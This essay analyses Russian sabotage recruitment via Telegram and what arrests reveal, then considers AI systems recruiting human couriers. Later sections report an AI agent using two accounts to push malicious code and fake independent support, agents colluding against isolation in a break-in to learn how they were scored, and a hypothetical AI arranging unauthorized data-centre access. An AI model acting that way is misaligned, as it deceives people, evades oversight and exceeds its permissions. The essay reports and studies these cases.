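- **Statements.** Baburov told reporters that the request came from his former submarine commander, Alexander Miroshnikov, through another shipmate. The shipmate's wife supported his story. Miroshnikov had died of cancer in early 2025. Baburov also left out the package's second trip, and said it first reached Riga by bus, while European law enforcement sources said it arrived at a parcel locker. Kovacs says he thought he was carrying massage cushions.
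- **Devices.** Lithuanian police caught a 17-year-old Ukrainian on his way to another attack with the same explosives as those in the parcels. He had got them from Šuranovas. Polish and Lithuanian authorities link the boy to fires at an Ikea in Vilnius and a Warsaw shopping centre.
- **Telegram accounts.** Sources in European security services told the journalists that Jarik's account had been involved in both fires and in a series of test parcels sent to the United States and Canada.
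- **Official records.** The journalists identified Jarik as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a 37-year-old Russian. They found that he had been on Russia's wanted list for smuggling until 2022 and had since used Ukrainian passports in two false names. They do not set out how they matched him to the account.
- **Leaked documents.** OCCRP reports that Dossier Center, a Russian investigative outlet, had obtained documents showing that a special GRU unit organised sabotage in Europe through social media. Dossier Center and a German newspaper later named two GRU officers as involved in the parcels.

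Payments seem to have been less useful for identifying people. Lithuanian investigators say the handlers offered and paid cryptocurrency, which can leave a trail of transactions but no name.

Mikhailov took his own orders from an account called Warrior. The journalists' sources say someone at GRU headquarters ran it. This is the most important claim about who was in charge and the hardest to check, because the journalists do not name the officials who made it. The evidence about the couriers is much firmer, since many of them are in custody or on trial.

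The reused username did a lot of damage to the network. Kovacs could give investigators a real name, Baburov, but it led them to a man in St Petersburg who can ignore a Lithuanian arrest warrant as long as he stays out of Europe. Chebanenko knew only the username "Jarik Deppa", but the same account linked the parcels to two large fires and a second parcel operation, although the low-level agents on these jobs may have known nothing about one another.

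(The couriers could be cross-links too. Polish authorities say that one of them also carried corn tins full of explosives, which the GRU planned to attach to drones.)

Countries had to cooperate because no single police force could have followed the package. Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada joined one investigation team. In February 2025, Bosnia and Herzegovina sent Poland Alexander Bezrukavyi, who was suspected of involvement in the test parcels. Russia had also asked for him, supposedly to try him for crimes at home.

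Bezrukavyi said little in public for a year and a half. Keshmer's *Si përfundoi një rus i arrestuar në Bosnje* reports that in August 2026 he began to tell a Warsaw court about his role. He may help the judges, but any handler he can identify has had two years' warning. Mikhailov fled when Polish authorities detained Chebanenko and Bezrukavyi. The journalists believe Mikhailov is in Azerbaijan.

Five other people are on trial in Vilnius, including Kovacs and Šuranovas, and all have pleaded not guilty. Officers describe them as operatives and intermediaries. Lrytas' *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla* (2026) reports that on 7 October the court heard a recording in which one man says border guards have appeared in his street and another tells him to delete all their messages.

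### What two datasets show

These two cases are unusually well documented. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) looks for wider patterns among 145 low-level agents. They were mostly men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented. More than a third took part in several operations, and more than a quarter worked in several countries.

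*Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), an article in The Moscow Times, argues for dropping the word "disposable" because it draws attention away from agents who have not been caught and are moving on to harder tasks. Schuurman made a similar change. His preprint, *Russia’s disposable agents* (2025), covered 127 people, while the finished study covers 145 and calls them "low-level agents".

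His network analysis found hierarchies with separate compartments, in which intelligence officers seem to use handlers and intermediaries so that Russia can deny involvement. But the abstract of the finished study, *Russia's low-level agents*, says that the officers' lapses limit Moscow's ability to claim ignorance, because some agents had direct links to Russian intelligence. Warrior may be an example. If the journalists' sources are right, someone at GRU headquarters gave orders to Mikhailov but also dealt directly with Vladyslav Derkavets, who collected the package in Kaunas and repacked it in a Vilnius hotel. Communicating only through Mikhailov would have avoided a direct link between headquarters and Derkavets, whom Poland later jailed.

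Schuurman's figure for reuse may be too high, because agents who do more jobs have more chances to be found. Suppose 80 recruits do one job each and 20 do three each, and police eventually solve one job in five. They would identify 16 of the first group and about 10 of the second, so repeat agents would make up 38 percent of the people in the data but only 20 percent of all recruits. Police who catch someone for one fire may also never learn about his earlier ones, which would make the figure too low. Even if the true share is well below a third, a fair number of these agents had worked before and could know about more than one operation.

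The other dataset comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. About 95 percent of these people had no formal ties to Russian intelligence, and about 90 percent acted with at least one other person.

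Many people seem to be missing from these numbers. If 17 of the 172 acted alone and the other 155 worked in pairs, each on one job, they would account for about 95 incidents. The remaining incidents must involve people who acted more than once or people nobody has identified, and probably both. ICCT added 29 older incidents in its latest update because many cases become public only when an investigation ends.

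German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while the dataset has 15 German incidents in four years, which gives some idea of what such a count can miss. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but it is hard to know because the culprits are rarely found. Both datasets therefore mainly describe low-level agents who were caught or identified.

ICCT also classes Earl's group as "believers", meaning agents who support the Kremlin. But the judge, who had much more evidence about Earl, thought he acted mainly out of greed.

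### Are these arrests dead ends?

Arresting these saboteurs may make little difference. Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, compared the work to whack-a-mole in a CNN report carried by KRDO, because Russia then hires several more people on Telegram. New cases keep appearing. On 10 November 2026, Poland announced the arrest of two Ukrainians, aged 24 and 25. Investigators allege that they photographed military sites and infrastructure and set cars on fire for Russian intelligence, according to Meduza's *Poland arrests two Ukrainians suspected of spying and sabotage for Russia* (2026).

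Landsbergis is probably right that arrests alone won't end the campaign. But police can still use what they learned from a recruit's phone after he is replaced, and in London they learned enough to arrest the people around Earl and prevent the attacks in Mayfair. Richard Moore, then head of MI6, said in 2024 that criminals working for cash were unreliable and that the authorities could usually "roll them up pretty effectively". He was talking about the recruits, not the Russians who hired them.

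Some evidence suggests that arrests also help investigators find recruiters. European Pravda, summarising a Financial Times report, says that after the London case European agencies gradually mapped a wider network of Wagner's low-level agents. Babel, reporting the same story, adds that most attacks have been thwarted because Russia gets cheap labour in large numbers but loses professionalism and secrecy. These claims come from unnamed officials with an interest in looking effective. The agencies may have mapped the network mostly by watching Wagner's public channels, with little help from Earl's phone.

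Earl's phone could still have helped, because Privet Bot advertised to half a million people and used the same name with all of them. When police in another country find that name on a suspect's phone, they can compare the suspect's instructions with Earl's. Contact chaining from the account would give messier results, because its contacts would include would-be saboteurs, bored teenagers and a fictitious person, Valeri Ivanov.

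Telegram could supply some of what the recruits don't know. In September 2024 its founder, Pavel Durov, said it would share data with authorities in response to valid legal requests. This might help police find a recruiter in Riga or Madrid, but they might identify one in Moscow and have no way to arrest him.

European investigators and journalists are getting better at finding recruiters' real names. In September 2026 UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs* identified Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a Cuban-born dance teacher in Russia, as the recruiter of at least a dozen low-level agents in four EU countries in 2024. The outlet is Ukrainian and hardly neutral, so the identification may be wrong.

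Identifying Mikhailov still has some value while he stays in Russia. Investigators can look for his other recruits, and he can no longer travel safely to countries that would extradite him. Russia may be able to reduce that travel risk. It put him back on its wanted list in March 2025, and Flis and colleagues suspect that this was to let Moscow demand his extradition if another country caught him. Bosnia refused to send Bezrukavyi to Russia, but another government might choose differently.

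A low-level agent's arrest usually does not lead to the arrest of his handler, but it is much less common that it gives investigators no useful leads at all. People often confuse these two outcomes.

### The counts

Prosecutors charged eight people over the London fire. Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted four of the other six. Earl was the first arrested, so his capture led to at most five of the six convictions, or 0.83 further arrests per person convicted. The true figure may be lower, because police could have found the arsonists through the cameras and the registered car without him.

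By the time Flis and colleagues published their account in 2025, police had detained at least twelve people over the parcels. Five were in prison in Poland, two were in custody in Lithuania, two had just been detained in Estonia, and three had been released. Šuranovas has since left custody and wears an electronic tag, according to Diena.lt's *Teismas*. Lithuanian investigators had identified at least 16 people by September 2026, while Radio Svoboda's *Диверсії у Європі. Росіянин почав свідчити у справі про посилки* gives 22 suspects for a five-country investigation. Neither total counts arrests, and the published accounts rarely show which detainee led police to which other suspect, so any average number of people exposed per arrest would be a guess.

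Baburov and Mikhailov have been identified and are free, and Miroshnikov is dead. In the London case, the judge could refer to Earl's handlers only by their usernames, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike.

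## What a person recruited by an AI system could reveal

Privet Bot, the Wagner account that recruited saboteurs on Telegram, seems to have needed a person behind its automatic menus. An AI system could now hold the whole conversation. It could find a recruit, give him a task, check his photographs of the result and pay him. He might never learn that no human had written to him.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported the arrest of anyone whom an AI system had recruited and directed in pursuit of its own goals. An AI system acts on its own goals, in this sense, when it pursues something nobody asked for, or carries out an ordinary instruction by means its operator never approved. (The operator is the person or company running it.)

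*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on AI agents that hire people, describes a partly similar case. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into royal grounds with a crossbow, planning to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he was an assassin, and it had replied "I'm impressed." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was partly why he went ahead. But Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, which did not hire him or set him tasks.

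What such an arrest would yield is therefore a matter of reasoning, though most of the parts needed for one already exist.

### The parts that exist

RentAHuman is an online marketplace, launched in February 2026, where AI agents can post paid tasks for people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had been posted through connections built for software rather than through the ordinary web page. That is not a count of AI employers, because people can use such connections too, and an AI agent that operated the web page through a browser would have looked like a person. Still, one account posted 20 tasks typically 28 seconds apart, which is faster than people normally write advertisements.

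Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a human or an AI system had posted a task. The site's field for poster type was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from the programmatic channels.

Half the payments offered were $25 or less. One task was to hand an item to a particular man in Barcelona at an exact time. In what seems to be the same advertisement, quoted by Krook, the item was a cold Pepsi. If it had been a memory card, this would have been a courier's job. Other tasks were to photograph a glacier with the location data attached, phone a public library and send the answers to a web address, or find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face.

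The study is better evidence that software can advertise for workers than that it can get them to do the work. Only 37 of the tasks were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

There is stronger evidence that AI agents will deceive strangers. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The models had open internet access, and AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

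In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes the institute's technical report, describes how the agent proposed the code from one account and vouched for it from another. When a stranger warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it from the first account and planned to post from the second a few minutes later, so that the support would look independent. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". A human reviewer refused the code anyway.

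Nobody had told the AI agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. AISI also cannot say how far the agent distinguished real people from characters in a test. The agent was trying to get these people to approve its code, so the incident is not an example of an AI agent hiring anyone.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, has proposed using AI to recruit spies. Its paper *The Digital Case Officer* describes an AI system that would pick out possible sources, befriend them under invented identities, make the recruitment pitch and then help to handle them. The system could keep up hundreds of conversations at once and recall earlier ones word for word. A human officer would make the final decision to recruit. The think tank expects China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to use AI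 in similar ways.

The proposal claims that no algorithm can build the trust needed to make someone betray his country, but then describes at length how an AI system might build it. Such trust may not matter much for small jobs, since the people who set fires for Privet Bot's account holder had little reason to trust him.

### A courier's arrest

Suppose police arrest Nina, a student who finds odd jobs online. For two months, an account called Leo has paid her €40 each time she collects an envelope and leaves it in a parcel locker. The envelopes contain access cards for a data centre, copied by an employee named Filip. Leo is an AI system. A small company told it to find cheap computing power, and it began arranging access to computers it had no permission to use.

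Nina was supposed to pick up the envelopes from a shelf in a café. Filip was late twice, and both times she took them from his hand.

She is in much the same position as the saboteurs whom Russia recruits on Telegram, and she can give police a fair amount:

| What Nina can supply | What police could learn | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages | What Leo asked for, and when | Who or what wrote them |
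| Leo's account name | Whether other recruits dealt with the same account | Who controls it |
| Payments | Which firm or cryptocurrency address sent them | Whose money it was |
| Her tasks | Places and times to check against cameras | What the cards were for |
| People she met | What Filip looks like, perhaps his name | Everyone she did not meet |

Nina may not know that Leo is an AI system, who operates it or what it is trying to achieve. She may also mislead police without meaning to. If Leo's messages were chatty and a little sarcastic, she might describe a man of about thirty. If police pressed her hard for his surname, she might invent one.

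Filip is much easier to find than Leo because he has a face, an employer and a home address, and police could arrest him the same day. But he also knows Leo only as a name on a screen. The two late arrivals created a cross-link, but the rollup that follows from it ends after one arrest.

Nina's messages could also contain evidence of whether a person wanted the crime. Krook imagines an AI agent telling a worker that its human asked for one thing but that it has decided to ask for another. If the operator never comes forward, a remark like that on Nina's phone might be the only such evidence that survives.

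If she agrees, she could also work undercover, as Victor Manuel Rocha had to promise to do. She could answer Leo's next message from a police station, and the next task would give detectives a place, a time and perhaps another person to watch.

### From the marketplace to the machine

Companies may have information that Nina doesn't. Suppose she found the job on a marketplace like RentAHuman. The public records that Mehta and Deshkumar collected include the poster's account number, display name and the time of each post. One account posted 20 tasks under three names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", but its number stayed the same. So if Nina worked for Leo and a stranger in another city worked for Mia, the marketplace might be able to show that the same account hired them both.

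Some tasks also included an address where workers should send their results. A few were web addresses that ran through Cloudflare, an internet company, to a private computer. Cloudflare might be able to tell police who set up the connection. Others were 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses to refer to itself. This suggests software on the poster's own machine was meant to collect the answers, but the address can't be used to locate that machine.

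The marketplace's records can also stop partway through a job. The researchers' screening rule flagged 18 tasks for contact or payment outside the site, and some of these moved the conversation to WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat. Police would then have to request records from those companies as well.

Police could next trace the money. A bank card normally leads to a named person, while cryptocurrency, as in the parcel-bomb case, may not. A name can also mislead police. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI system that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen credentials. Eight of the RentAHuman tasks also involved opening accounts in bulk for somebody else. The person named on Leo's account could therefore be a victim, or a recruit who knows no more than Nina.

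Leo might use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The operator exchanges text with the model through an account. The provider probably has the customer's contact and payment details, and may also have kept the conversation. How long it keeps the text depends on the company and the law it works under.

Providers sometimes notice misuse before any arrest. Krook cites Anthropic, which in November 2025 identified Chinese hackers who had used its model Claude against thirty targets. He also cites the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against Microsoft as precedent for court orders to preserve chat logs, though that is a civil case and only an indirect guide to what a criminal court would do.

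Prosecutors already use such conversations as evidence. The Block's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto* describes an affidavit that quotes ChatGPT advising the suspect, Patrick Yaroch, on what to do with a million dollars. ChatGPT recommended Portugal, and Yaroch had bought a ticket there. He later pleaded guilty to stealing $2.47 million, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Agent Admits to Stealing $2.47M in Crypto From 35 Investigations* (2026).

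Yaroch was discussing his own plans, so the conversation led to him. Nina has never had an account with Leo's provider and can't tell police which company it is. Detectives would probably have to find the operator through the marketplace or the payments, then the provider through the operator's bills.

Alternatively, the operator can run a downloaded model on hardware it controls. Krook points out that a user of an open-source model may not need an account. No provider would then have a copy of the conversation. If the operator rents the machine, the hosting company should know who pays for it and may be able to give police a copy of the disk, but if the operator owns the machine, police have to find the building where it is kept.

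If the AI system runs on a company's servers, police can ask the company for records, though these may be incomplete. If the operator runs it on a private machine instead, police may get nothing for years. But once they find the building where the machine is kept, a morning's search could produce more than any company would have, because the operator's original instructions, the software, the saved conversations and the list of recruits might all be on that machine.

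Leo might also use several models at once. Krook describes a team of AI agents built on models from different companies, so each company would hold only part of the evidence. Some of those companies, like some handlers, would be in countries that ignore requests from foreign police.

### Separate recruits, shared records

An AI handler seems well suited to compartmentalization because it could talk to each recruit separately, under a different name, and would have less need to use one person for several jobs. The KGB sent Harry Gold to two spies because it was short of couriers, but Leo could advertise for a new courier each time. By this argument, Nina's arrest should lead to nobody else, and it leads to Filip only because he was late.

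This has limits. Only 14 of the 303 RentAHuman tasks needed a worker at a particular place, and in a small town the same few people might answer every advertisement. Some of Russia's low-level agents did several jobs, and a handler has the same reason to use a reliable courier again whether the handler is human or an AI system.

The counterargument is that an AI recruiter has to keep records. A language model does not normally retain one conversation when it starts the next, so other software has to save the text and supply it again. If Leo asks Nina how her chemistry exam went, a file somewhere contains her earlier mention of it. The system that SCSP imagines would keep every exchange so that a human officer could audit it or take over. One such archive could identify every recruit, including people who have never heard of one another. Julius Rosenberg protected the people he handled by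 staying silent, but police who had Leo's archive would not need a confession.

Some invented numbers show how these two arguments combine. Suppose Leo directs 40 people, none of whom knows another, and each arrest gives police a 5 percent chance of reaching the archive. If they do reach it, they can identify half of the other 39 and catch half of those, which is about ten people. The average is then

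39 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49 further arrests

This is almost the same as the 0.5 for Ben, the depot photographer, who knew four people. But about 59 percent of arrests like Ben's would lead to nobody, compared with about 95 percent of arrests like these, and the remaining 5 percent of these would be disastrous for the network.

Each additional arrest would also increase the risk to Leo's operator. If police in different places caught 20 recruits, and each arrest had an independent 5 percent chance of leading to the archive, the chance that at least one would lead there would be about 64 percent. But the chances would not be independent, because a machine in a country that refuses to cooperate would block all 20 investigations.

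The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much investigators can learn from such records. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring their evaluation. METR reached these findings within weeks, while MI5 took far longer to learn as much about the Cambridge Five spy ring.

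AISI did something similar on a smaller scale. Its staff reviewed all 122 runs by scanning the transcripts with software and having experts read them. They then worked with GitHub, the site where the malicious code had appeared, to notify the users the AI agent had contacted. The equivalent for Leo would be a list of everyone it had ever written to.

Both incidents also suggest that AI agents will not reliably keep things separate. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation were supposed to be isolated but found a way to communicate. In the British tests, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. If Nina's handler and another recruit's handler share a login, police have a link between the two recruits that neither of them knows about. Jarik Deppa's reused Telegram account gave investigators a similar link.

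However, OpenAI and the institute ran these AI agents themselves, so they could access the records from the start, whereas police who arrest Nina start with a phone.

An archive would also include many people who had done nothing. The typical RentAHuman task drew 29 applications, so ten tasks could leave police with 290 applicants and ten workers. Most of the hundreds of people talking to a digital case officer would not have agreed to anything yet, and some might think they were talking to a friend. The archive could also be wrong about people. The AI agent in the most serious British case seems to have mistaken the project for part of the challenge and attacked it.

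Which argument matters more probably depends on the operator. A foreign intelligence service would guard the archive, so investigators who arrested Nina would probably get no further than Filip. The small company in her case never wanted stolen access cards, so it seems to have every reason to hand over its archive. An AI system that acts on its own goals could therefore be easier to expose than one that a hostile state directs.

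Fear of prosecution might make the company hesitate. According to Tucker, some legal experts think a criminal investigation into such an autonomous attack would face an extremely high burden. Ryan Calo, quoted by the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, believes a company would have to have been at least reckless. But he adds that showing it could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Each new incident therefore gives a company in this position more reason to consult its lawyer before calling the police.

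### Whether Nina is guilty, and whether she talks

English law has long had a rule for people who unknowingly carry out someone else's crime. In an old case that Krook retells, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. His wife was an "innocent agent" because she didn't know about the poison.

Nina's position likewise depends on what she knew. To convict her of helping with a crime, prosecutors must show that she knew its essential facts, such as that the envelopes held stolen access cards, but not that she knew Leo was an AI system. Jakeem Rose did not know that Russia was behind the warehouse fire in London, but he knew he was helping to burn down a warehouse. A court can also convict a helper even when it cannot convict whoever gave the orders, so the fact that nobody can prosecute Leo doesn't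 protect Nina.

The courier might still be guilty if she suspected something and deliberately didn't ask. Krook calls this wilful ignorance and thinks it could supply the guilty mind that the law requires. Someone paid her €40 twice a week to walk an envelope across town, so a jury might doubt that she suspected nothing.

Conspiracy would be harder to prove. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, explains that a conspirator must knowingly join an agreement to commit a crime and intend the crime to happen. Nina's only agreement was with software, so unless she and Filip had a separate understanding, it is hard to see whom she conspired with.

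If Nina really knew nothing, she has an excellent reason to talk. Unlike Dylan Earl, whose messages convicted him, she can use hers as her defence, so she should want detectives to read every one, and they would not need to offer her a deal. But they could easily lose her cooperation by treating her as the mastermind. Krook warns that when the operator is unknown, the worker may be the only identifiable human in the case, and police will have a strong incentive to find a way to hold her responsible. If that happened, a sensible lawyer would tell Nina to say nothing.

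If she did suspect something, prosecutors could use the same messages to convict her. Perhaps she once asked Leo whether this was legal and he changed the subject. That would give her a reason to delete the conversation and claim she never wondered. She would also have a reason to bargain, but police already have her phone, so she has little to offer except information about Filip. American sentence reductions for cooperators depend on help against another person. Because Leo is an AI system, what she says about him might not reduce her sentence unless it leads to the operator or another recruit.

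Krook proposes strict liability for workers, meaning guilt without proof of intent, where the risk of working for an AI agent is common knowledge. He also thinks courts may come to expect workers to make reasonable checks before accepting a task. Strict liability might well make people more careful about what they agree to carry, but it would take away the innocent worker's best reason to cooperate, because showing police the messages would prove the offence rather than disprove it. Prosecutors might then have to offer immunity for information that Nina would have given them without it.

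Police might also get more information from her by telling her that Leo is an AI system. SCSP warns that a source who discovers that he risked his life for a machine could feel betrayed and stop cooperating with it. This probably matters less to someone earning €40 an errand than to someone who thought Leo was a friend. Detectives would also have to know that Leo is an AI system, and on the day of the arrest they may not.
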